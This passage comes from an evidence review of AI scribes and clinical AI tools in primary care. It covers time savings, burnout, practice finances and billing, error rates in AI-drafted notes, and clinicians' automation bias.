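A comparison group shows what would have happened without the scribe. Without one at UCLA, Nabla would have appeared to save 41 seconds a note instead of 23. But the comparison group didn't fully remove the problem of relying on volunteers. According to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the UCLA paper, the researchers recruited physicians through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders. The Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians willing to use the technology. Both trials show what scribes do for interested clinicians,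 and reluctant ones might benefit less.

The two trials also couldn't hide from clinicians whether they had a scribe. Clinicians who expect a new tool to help, or hope to keep it, may rate their exhaustion a little lower for that reason alone. Computer logs are less open to this problem because a clinician's opinion of the scribe doesn't change the time recorded for working on a note.

Still, high exhaustion fell by 21 percentage points in Wisconsin, about as much as burnout fell in the studies without a comparison group. The measures differ, but wishful answers probably don't explain all of the improvement. However, a pilot in a Hawaii medical group, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found no significant change in burnout, although its clinicians reported less work on notes. The evidence supports a modest average benefit for clinicians who want a scribe, and it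 is weaker for everyone else.

### Feeling better without saving much time

At UCLA, physicians using DAX did not clearly save time, but they reported at least as much relief from exhaustion as those using Nabla. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, thinks the modest time savings it found are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout found in other studies.

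One likely reason is that a scribe reduces how much a clinician has to remember. Without one, she has to remember the dates, doses and family history for her note while listening to a patient describe chest pain. If she sees the next patient before writing the note, she has to keep two histories apart. A scribe records the details, and correcting a draft at the end of the day may feel easier than writing a note from scratch, even if it takes nearly as long.

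The Wisconsin researchers interviewed ten of their clinicians after the trial and heard about greater focus on the patient and less mental strain. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) reports a study in Singapore in which five trained observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe, compared with 5.3 without it. Clinicians using the scribe spent 77% of the consultation in eye contact with the patient, up from 70%. Patients would probably notice this change, which EHR logs don't record.

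This study measured time with stopwatches instead of logs, and the saving was still less than a minute per consultation. That helps answer the objection that logs may not reflect the real time documentation takes, since the EHR can't record work such as jotting reminders on paper between visits.

### Why clinicians overestimate the savings

Clinicians who feel relieved may overestimate how much time they have saved. In the Hawaii pilot, most clinicians reported saving hours a week on EHR work outside clinic hours, while the logs showed an average of 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little more than an hour over five days. The logs covered only the frequent users, who would likely save the most, so the gap may be wider for the whole group.

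A small hospital pilot at Stanford found a similar gap between perceived and measured time savings. It tested an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, which explain a patient's hospital stay to the next clinician. About two thirds of the physicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved more than 15 minutes per summary. But the measured saving was 2.9 minutes, which could be due to chance, TechTarget reports. Three of the ten who answered the pilot's survey reported a higher mental load than before.

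Elation's surveys therefore aren't unusual in finding that many users report saving time. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners, 80% of the 141 who used an ambient scribe reported spending less time on documentation, and 70% reported less mental load. In Elation's fall 2026 survey, 64% of clinicians reported saving time and 48% reported less stress or burnout. These lower figures are believable if "saving time" can mean saving a few minutes. But Elation also converts impressions like these into hours, which is harder to justify.

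### A tool that clinicians barely opened

Expectation may also explain some of the relief. In early 2026, UCLA researchers tested an AI tool that summarizes patients' charts. The tool is made by the EHR company Epic and has a similar purpose to Elation's Clinical Insights. The trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes a plan to randomly assign 284 outpatient physicians to the tool or usual care for 90 days.

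In Yesil Science's summary of the results, *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), the tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Work exhaustion still fell by 0.24 points on a 4-point scale, about as much as with the scribes in the earlier UCLA trial. Task load, a measure of how demanding the work feels, fell by 27 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 32 to 40 points for the scribes.

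Yet clinicians interacted with only 14% of the summaries, and the rate halved between the first month and the third. It is therefore odd that the summaries relieved them nearly as much as a tool that writes their notes. They may have read summaries without clicking on them, or found it reassuring to have one available for a complicated patient. But the result also makes it more plausible that clinicians report feeling better partly because they received a new tool. If so, some of the benefit in the scribe trials has the same cause and may fade.

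### Time that comes back as editing

Checking and correcting an AI scribe's draft uses up some of the time the scribe saves. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* tested this in simulated primary care visits. Documentation took 36.3% of the encounter when clinicians wrote their own notes and 11.2% with an AI scribe. But the encounters weren't significantly shorter when the time for reviewing and editing was included.

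Human scribes hand over a more finished note than AI scribes do, so physicians spend less time editing it. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, includes a study of 710 emergency department visits. For adult patients, physicians in that study spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. An AI scribe may therefore save time for physicians who type their own notes but take up more time for those who already have a human scribe.

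Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians also spend some of the saved time on other EHR work, such as answering messages or reviewing test results. The primary care clinicians in their study can't have done much of this, because their total EHR time fell by 25.0 minutes, almost as much as their documentation time (26.9 minutes).

### Do clinicians get their evenings back?

For most primary care clinicians, after-hours work seems to fall only slightly, if at all. The JAMA study estimated a reduction of 3.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours in primary care, and the true effect could be zero. These clinicians had been doing about 3.7 hours of EHR work outside their schedule for every eight scheduled hours, so the estimated reduction is less than 2%.

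The Wisconsin trial found a drop of 30 minutes a day, but a few extreme values strongly influenced that figure. When the researchers removed the top 3% of observations, the drop shrank to about 11 minutes, with an interval that reached zero. The time saved on notes hardly changed in a similar check, which is a good reason to trust it more. At Duke, after-hours work was largely unaffected.

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants may be an exception. Those with a scribe in the JAMA study did 19.7 minutes less after-hours work (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 34.0), while attending physicians showed no change. In *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, Bruce (2026) similarly reports that these clinicians regained 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians did. After-hours work at Jefferson fell by up to 16.6%, which is the best result, not the typical one.

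Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define after-hours work. A Massachusetts study of primary care practices, described in I.M. Matters (2025), counted work between 5:30 p.m. and 7 a.m. on weekdays, plus work on weekends and holidays. The JAMA study counted all EHR work outside a clinician's scheduled hours or on days without scheduled patients. A physician who sees no patients on Wednesdays and catches up on charts that morning is working after hours by the JAMA definition but not by the Massachusetts one.

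A scribe also does nothing about the refill requests, lab results and messages that fill much of an evening.

### Where the time goes

If total EHR time in primary care fell by 25 minutes and after-hours work by only about 3, most of the time saved must be during the clinic day. Clinicians didn't use it to see many more patients. In the JAMA study, primary care clinicians with a scribe had 0.18 more visits a week, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the increase across all specialties was about half a visit a week.

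The logs don't show what clinicians do when they aren't using the EHR, but the Singapore study provides some evidence. Total time per patient, including preparation and documentation, was about the same with the scribe (13.2 minutes) as without it (13.7), but clinicians spent less of it on the note and more of it looking at the patient. That is close to the most common first choice among Elation's clinicians, more time with patients (37%). The 32% whose first choice was less after-hours work are more likely to be disappointed.

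A practice could still use the time differently. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the six-system study, found that after 30 days with a scribe, clinicians were more likely to agree that they could add a patient to the day's schedule in an urgent case. An owner may then be tempted to add patients every day. The Stanford pilot's researchers warn that the relief could disappear if hospitals use it to pressure clinicians to see more patients, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

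## Will practices need AI to survive financially?

AI alone probably won't decide whether most independent practices survive. In the best studies, an AI scribe brings in a few hundred dollars more a month per clinician, and a small cut in insurers' payment rates would cancel that gain. Practices may still come to need AI if others use it to bill more fully and insurers respond by lowering their rates. A practice without AI would then receive the lower rates with no extra billing to offset them.

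### How a practice earns and spends

Under fee-for-service, a practice's income is roughly the number of visits multiplied by the average payment per visit. The payment depends on the visit's level, from 1 to 5, which reflects how complex the decisions were or how long the visit took. Medicare gives each service a number of relative value units (RVUs) and pays a set dollar amount per unit. The practice pays for staff, rent, software and insurance out of this income, and the owners keep what remains. Most of those costs are the same whether a clinician sees 18 or 20 patients in a day, so most of the income from the last two visits goes to the owners.

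A membership practice's income depends on how many members it has and what they pay each month, so an extra visit brings in little or nothing. Value-based contracts tie part of a practice's payment to the quality or total cost of its patients' care. For example, a practice that keeps its patients out of the hospital might receive a share of what the insurer saves.

Last winter, Elation Health asked 280 clinicians about practice finances in its Primary Care Pulse survey. More than 80% were worried about their practice's financial stability over the next one to three years, according to Medical Economics (2026). Payment rates from government and private insurers were the top financial pressure for 64%, ahead of staffing, technology and overhead. Among those who accept insurance, 27% already took some membership or cash payments, and another 18% had value-based contracts.

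Other data suggest the worry is justified. Solo physicians' pay fell by 3.8% in 2025, the largest drop in any practice setting, according to *Physician compensation by practice setting* (Becker's ASC, 2026). Larger groups have coped by producing more. In a survey of 451 medical groups by AMGA, their trade association, about half of the growth in clinicians' pay came from higher output rather than better rates (Jasmine Pennic, *AMGA 2026 Survey*, 2026).

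The 58% of clinicians in the Pulse survey who called AI essential to the future of primary care don't necessarily expect it to fix their finances. Elation's statement lists less documentation time and lower burnout among AI's benefits but doesn't mention higher income. About 68% of all respondents were making plans to deal with their financial worries. Of these, 38% were increasing their marketing, 31% adding clinicians or locations, 28% expanding their services and 15% adopting new payment models, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *80% of PCPs concerned about finances* (2026), which doesn't list AI among the plans.

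AI could help a practice financially by making room for more visits, supporting higher billing codes, reducing staff time, preventing denied claims, or keeping clinicians from leaving. It can't change what Medicare pays for a given service.

### More visits and fuller codes

In the JAMA study of five academic institutions, Rotenstein and colleagues also multiplied the visits at each billing level by Medicare's 2025 rates. They estimated that a scribe brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician (95% confidence interval $87 to $248). None of the institutions required clinicians with a scribe to see more patients. The extra revenue could have come from filling empty slots, billing more visits at levels 4 and 5, or both.

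*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who had a scribe with 867 who didn't. Those with a scribe billed 1.81 more RVUs a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, and had 0.80 more visits a week. UCSF was also one of the five institutions in the JAMA study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

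The $3,044 figure may be too low for an independent practice. UCSF's summary gives the increases as 5.8% for RVUs and 2.8% for visits, which implies that physicians billed about 31 RVUs over 29 visits a week. At $32 per RVU, that is about $35 a visit. Medicare pays more than that for nearly any office visit with a physician, so the RVU count probably leaves out the part of the fee meant for overhead, which an independent practice would collect.

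A much higher figure comes from *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology. It cites a hospital system that gained $1,004 a month per clinician after adopting an AI scribe, as level 4 visits rose by 7% and level 5 visits by 5%. The figure originally comes from a report distributed by Suki, an AI scribe company, on the financial return from its product. PHTI doesn't mention a comparison group.

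| Source | Who had a scribe | Extra visits per week | Extra income per clinician per month (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 clinicians at five institutions | 0.49 | $167 ($87 to $248) |
| Holmgren and colleagues | 698 physicians at UCSF | 0.80 | $254 ($121 to $385)* |
| PHTI, citing a report on Suki | One hospital system | Not given | $1,004 |

The starred figures convert the published RVUs into dollars a month.

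The two studies with comparison groups are at the bottom of this wide range. Visit levels have been rising for a decade, so a hospital system that only compares its billing before and after adopting a scribe will credit the scribe with some increase that would have happened anyway.

### How many visits pay for a scribe?

An extra 0.49 visits a week is about 2.1 a month, so if the whole $167 came from extra visits, each was worth about $79. This is a reasonable, cautious figure for a break-even calculation because private insurers often pay more than Medicare.

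Scribes vary in price. Doximity's is free for verified US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*), but users have to transfer the notes to their EHR themselves. The table uses three hypothetical monthly prices for a paid scribe. Its last column assumes that half the payment for each extra visit goes to costs the visit creates, such as supplies and a medical assistant's time.

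| Price per clinician per month | Extra visits needed at $79 | Extra visits needed if half goes to costs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 3 |
| $200 | 3 | 6 |
| $400 | 6 | 11 |

These targets look easy to meet because the 27 minutes a scribe saves per eight scheduled hours are enough for one short visit. Over 20 clinic days, that would be 20 visits, or nearly $1,600 a month.

In practice, the 0.18 visits a week that primary care clinicians added in the JAMA study would bring in only about $60 a month, too little to cover even the cheapest scribe in the table. The time saved comes two or three minutes at a time, too little to fit in another patient. Across all specialties, however, clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits added about one visit a week, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants added nearly two. At that rate, a nurse practitioner's extra visits would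 cover a $400 scribe, or nearly cover it if half the payment went to costs.

Higher billing codes pay for a scribe more easily than extra visits do, because they can raise the income from visits the clinician already has. At UCSF, visits with a scribe brought in 0.04 more RVUs each (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07), or about $1.30. At that rate, a family physician with 300 visits a month would earn roughly $390 more without seeing more patients. This is a rough estimate because the UCSF physicians came from many specialties, but it suggests that coding matters more than visit volume to a busy practice.

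Neither sum is large compared with the practice's total income. At $79 a visit, 300 visits bring in about $24,000 a month. If insurers cut their rates by 1%, the physician would lose about $240 a month, more than the average gain in the JAMA study.

### Why insurers object

A fuller note can justify a higher billing code without any change in the care. For example, a physician who is running late might adjust a patient's drugs for both diabetes and high blood pressure but write only about the diabetes. That note may support only a level 3 visit. If a scribe recorded both conditions, the note could support level 4, which the physician should have billed.

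Insurers see AI coding as raising the price of the same care. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* estimates that about $2.3 billion in spending may be tied to more aggressive coding with AI. According to Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026), the consulting firm PwC expects the cost of treating people in employer health plans to rise by 9% in 2027, and insurers told PwC that AI coding is among their main cost pressures. Patients can pay more too, because many owe a percentage of the bill.

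The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the charge "unsubstantiated" and points to older, sicker patients. Billing data alone can't settle the dispute. In AMGA's survey, primary care visits fell by 2.2% while RVUs rose by 2.0%, so each visit carried about 4% more RVUs. AMGA attributes this to more complex patients, but better notes or upcoding (billing a higher level than the visit justifies) would produce the same pattern. Holmgren and colleagues couldn't tell accurate coding from upcoding either.

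The two sides seem to disagree less in private about whether scribes raise billing. Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, told Advisory Board (2026) in April that investors, insurers and providers all privately accepted that scribes do. She said insurers could pay the higher bills, move expensive visits to a lower billing level, or cut their rates.

In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Other insurers have delayed or withdrawn similar policies after physicians and state regulators objected, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict the practice.

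Dai and colleagues expect these responses to erode the gains over time, and warn that late adopters could miss the temporary increase and still face the lower rates. This is the best argument that practices will need AI. If insurers cut their rates by 2%, the family physician with 300 visits a month would lose about $470. A scribe would recover $390 of that through higher codes, before she pays for the scribe. She would then need AI, even though it would have left her slightly worse off than before anyone had it.

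How likely this is depends on how far small practices fall behind. PHTI suggests that practices without these tools tend to be smaller, rural and independent, but the data it cites come from a survey of hospitals about predictive AI. The AMA's data on physicians show a smaller gap. *Ready for health AI?* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that 64% of physicians in private practice used AI, compared with 72% of employed physicians. The two groups used it at nearly the same rate for billing codes, charts and visit notes (22% and 21%). A free scribe is available, so price alone needn't stop a small practice from using AI, though 20% of the AI-using clinicians in Elation's survey still named cost as a barrier.

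### Staff time and denied claims

Savings in the back office could matter more to a small practice than a few extra visits, but the evidence is limited. Elation's figure for the drop in manual billing work doesn't show how many paid hours its customers saved. Keshni Ramnanan, the chief medical officer of a Wisconsin group that cares for nursing home patients, told the AMA that AI for scheduling, billing and faxes had produced some savings, but she didn't give an amount. She also said her group couldn't afford the AI features in the big hospital EHRs.

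Prior authorization is a clearer place to save money. According to PHTI, each round of a request costs the provider about $20 to $30, so avoiding ten rounds a month would save a practice $200 to $300. However, the practice benefits only if it pays for fewer staff hours or gives staff more useful work. Insurers are also automating their side, and participants in a PHTI workshop described "bot wars," in which the two sides' software sends more and more messages about the same request. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost once the price of the software is included.

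Holmgren and colleagues found no change in the share of claims insurers denied. That is mildly reassuring, since insurers weren't rejecting the fuller bills outright, but the scribe didn't prevent denials either. Tools that check a request before it goes out may do better. In a pilot at Cleveland Clinic, Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits for insurers, reported 68% fewer denials for missing information. However, Optum measured its own product, and the denials were for prescriptions. A primary care practice earns nothing from a drug that a pharmacy dispenses, so avoiding these denials would save staff time but add no revenue.

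Appeals may be a better opportunity. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, providers and patients appeal only 12% of prior authorization denials, but insurers reverse 82% of the ones they appeal. AI makes appeal letters easy to write. The success rate would probably fall if everyone appealed, because people now tend to appeal the strongest cases.

### Clinicians who stay

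Losing a clinician can cost a practice far more than software. If a departure cost a hypothetical $250,000 in recruitment and lost visits, a ten-clinician practice paying $200 a month per clinician for AI scribes would break even by preventing one departure about every ten years. Even at a quarter of that cost, one prevented departure would pay for two and a half years of scribes.

It is hard to know whether a scribe prevents any departures. The trials that found less exhaustion lasted weeks or months, too short to show whether physicians stay for years. In Doximity's *How AI, Workforce Shortages, and Shifting Pay Are Redefining Medicine* (2026), 44% of physicians said they were at least somewhat likely to leave clinical practice within two years, and about three in four would accept lower pay for more autonomy or better working lives. A tool that makes the day less tiring could plausibly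 keep some of them.

In the Pulse survey of Elation's own customers, only 2% of clinicians were considering leaving primary care. Elation contrasts this with national figures as high as 44%, but the surveys may have asked different questions, and clinicians who had already given up on their practices were unlikely to answer Elation's. If the 2% is roughly right, keeping clinicians is a weaker reason for these practices to buy AI than it is for a hospital with unhappy employees.

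### Time that nobody pays for

Only one of the 120 clinicians in Pennic's account of the fall survey ranked seeing more patients first, yet three quarters expect practices to need AI to survive financially. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), another UCSF study, explains that a scribe produces a financial return only if physicians use the saved time for more billable work. If they go home earlier instead, that benefit may be worth the money, but it doesn't help the practice cover its expenses.

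An owner who wants more visits would also struggle to know which physicians have time for them. The study compared what 242 physicians believed about their documentation time with what the EHR recorded, and found no overall association. Physicians whose time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe had significantly reduced it. The owner could easily give extra patients to physicians who wrongly believe they have time to spare.

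Some of what clinicians want does pay under fee-for-service. Insurers let practices bill visits by time, so a much longer visit can qualify for a higher billing level, though five more minutes often won't be enough. The 12% who put preventive care first could bill for more wellness visits. Clinicians also seem to recognize that coding matters more than speed. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analyzes clinicians' comments about scribes. Several said scribes hadn't helped them see more patients, and many valued scribes for complete notes and help with coding.

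Membership practices largely avoid the tension because their patients pay for the clinician's time and attention. At a hypothetical fee of $75 a month, three members who join or decide not to leave would cover a $200 scribe, and they keep paying in months when they don't visit. Membership practices that don't bill insurers gain nothing from higher codes. Value-based contracts are less predictable. Time spent keeping a patient with heart failure out of the hospital can pay well, but only if the contract shares the savings. In Medicare Advantage, a fuller list of diagnoses raises what the government pays the insurer, but the practice may receive none of the increase.

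The survey's answers can be consistent for a practice that charges membership fees or shares in savings. For a practice that depends on fee-for-service, they are consistent only if AI raises revenue through medical coding or lowers costs, and the evidence that it lowers costs is weak.

### Who gains from the saved time?

Physicians disagree about who should gain financially from AI. In Doximity's August 2026 report, 44% said physicians should benefit most financially if AI lets them do more clinical work in the same time, as did 50% of those in primary care, according to a September briefing from Advisory Board (2026). But when Doximity asked about a service that takes much less time and effort because of AI, only 36% thought their pay should change, and 43% thought it should stay the same. The published summary doesn't show whether the 36% wanted higher or lower pay.

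A fifth of physicians already face higher productivity expectations because of AI, and 42% worry that they will in the future, Hughes (2026) reports in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*. Still, two thirds expect that keeping up with AI will give them an earnings advantage over colleagues, according to Littrell (2026) in *If AI makes physicians faster, who gets paid*.

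The owners of an independent practice don't have to bargain with an employer over the savings, but they share them with the software company, through the subscription, and possibly with insurers. RVUs partly reflect how long a service takes, and PHTI expects that insurers may eventually revalue services to account for AI. A company that advertises savings of two hours a day also gives insurers a reason to pay less for each visit.

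## Can clinicians stay in charge of what AI produces?

Clinicians can keep the final say over AI, but they don't reliably catch its mistakes. In Elation's survey, 91% of AI-using clinicians want AI to assist them while they stay in charge of decisions. To do more than sign off on AI output, they need time to check it, a way to see where it came from, the skill to notice errors, and the freedom to refuse the tool.

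Time may be the hardest of these to protect. In primary care, an AI scribe saves 27 minutes per eight scheduled hours, after subtracting the time clinicians already spend checking its drafts. A clinician who sees 20 patients in those hours and spends one more minute checking each draft loses 20 of the 27 minutes. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, warns in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that employers who expect more efficiency may leave clinicians less time for review.

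### How often are AI notes wrong?

Two studies that counted errors very differently both found errors in roughly one in three AI-drafted notes. Far fewer notes contain an error that could seriously harm a patient.

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians, most of them in family or internal medicine, tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024. They reviewed 356 draft notes from their own visits, usually the same day, and rated each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 68% of the drafts raised no concerns and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm. At that rate, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would get about one draft with such an error each day.

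The physicians sorted the errors mainly into three types:

- **Omissions** (18% of drafts) leave out something the physician would have included. One draft didn't mention a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.
- **Invented content** (11.5%) is information that nobody mentioned during the visit.
- **Wrong inclusion or attribution** (9.3%) puts something real from the conversation in the wrong place. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

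A clinician who remembers the visit can notice an invented diagnosis because it is on the screen. A wrong attribution is harder to spot because the words sound familiar. An omission may be the hardest, since the clinician has to remember what is missing. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports a test of six scribes for primary care. Every product omitted something, yet the reviewers rated all the notes good or excellent.

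In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial scribes. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. Two AI models then tried to refute each serious candidate, and a third settled disagreements. Errors survived this process in 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%), and in 43% of those from British primary care consultations.

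Some of these errors would be dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two scribes also wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls.

The scribes had no patient records to work from, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates that an EHR would normally supply. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%.

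| Study | Material | Who looked for errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits | The physician who saw the patient | 32% raised a concern; 5.3% could cause serious harm |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from recorded or scripted consultations | AI models, with two clinicians checking samples | 31.3% had at least one verified error |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes | 50 doctors | 1.47% of sentences contained invented content |

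The figure from Asgari and colleagues, some of whom have ties to a scribe company, looks much lower because they counted sentences instead of notes. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing an invention and the errors are spread evenly, a hypothetical 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one. They judged 44% of the inventions significant, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

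The definition of an error matters even more. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a sample of notes under stricter and more lenient standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians agreed with nearly all the verified errors they checked, but they also accepted every error the AI panel had rejected. The panel may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them. Either way, a practice can't compare two scribes by their advertised error rates without knowing how each company counted errors.

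### Are clinicians' own notes better?

Clinicians make mistakes in their notes too. In one vendor's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits.

Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote from recordings of the same five primary care visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the human ones higher in every case. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). But these clinicians only had to listen and write. A physician who also has to examine the patient and writes the note in the evening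 might do worse.

The recordings included background noise, face masks and non-native English speakers, and in those conditions the AI scribes were less consistent than people. Patients who already struggle to make themselves understood may therefore get the worst notes.

Chart summaries have similar problems. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a generative AI tool in a hospital's EHR that doctors found easy to use. The tool invented details and ignored most of the patient's record.

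### Do clinicians correct the drafts?

At UC Davis, physicians typically changed 9% of the words in a draft, and they left 14.9% of the 960 drafts with editing data unchanged. They may have read those unchanged drafts and found nothing to fix, since two thirds of the drafts they reviewed had nothing wrong with them. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Specialty and writing style explain some of that range, but some physicians were probably checking much less carefully than others.

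None of these studies counted the errors that remained after a clinician signed. That number matters most to patients, and experiments with deliberately flawed advice suggest it isn't close to zero.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of this bias in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

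Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

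However, every physician in this trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Part of the gap could be because good advice helped the physicians who received it.

An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists comes closer to showing how trust builds up. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms each group rated correctly:

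| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Primary care clinicians using an AI scribe face a similar but subtler problem. If one draft in 19 contains a serious error, a clinician can easily read a whole day's notes without finding one, and may read the next day's less closely. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies, which helps patients overall but makes it harder for clinicians to stay alert.

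### Do visible sources help?

Citations make AI answers easier to check but also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

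Overall, the tool clearly helped. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and physicians corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones.

When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, those who saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign how convincing the sources were, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. But these physicians had looked at the sources and rated them, which is more than a busy clinician will do with most of the numbered citations in a chart summary.

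Explanations don't seem to solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the software showed them a visual explanation.

### When AI improves decisions

AI advice can also improve clinicians' diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses during it. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, with the assistant switched on at random. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). One author works for the company that makes the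 assistant, and the physicians couldn't look anything up when it was off, which probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be in practice.

The assistant also ran in the background when physicians couldn't see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Since some physicians made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, agreeing with a wrong AI isn't always automation bias. A difficult case can mislead a physician and a computer in the same way.

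The best evidence from real primary care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reviews what clinicians enter in the medical record and warns them about possible mistakes. In a 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI of nearly 40,000 visits, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex.

A randomized trial followed at 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found that officers with AI Consult recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of other officers' patients. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group, but the difference could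 have been due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Most people who visit a clinic get better anyway, so even a good tool can prevent few failures.

The officers in this trial mostly showed the opposite of automation bias. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. The experts judged that 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified, and in at least 521 of those, the officer hadn't followed it in full. Clinicians who are in charge can ignore good advice, and that can also harm patients.

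### Skills, training and the power to refuse

A clinician can catch an AI's mistake only if she could have done the work herself. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills to AI, and those in their first ten years of practice were more concerned than others. The November survey that Vaidya covers also found concern about AI's effect on newer employees.

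These worries aren't measurements of lost skill, but the mammogram study makes them plausible because the least experienced readers did worst when the suggestions were wrong. A new nurse practitioner who has always had a scribe and a diagnostic assistant may never build the experience that partly protected the senior radiologists.

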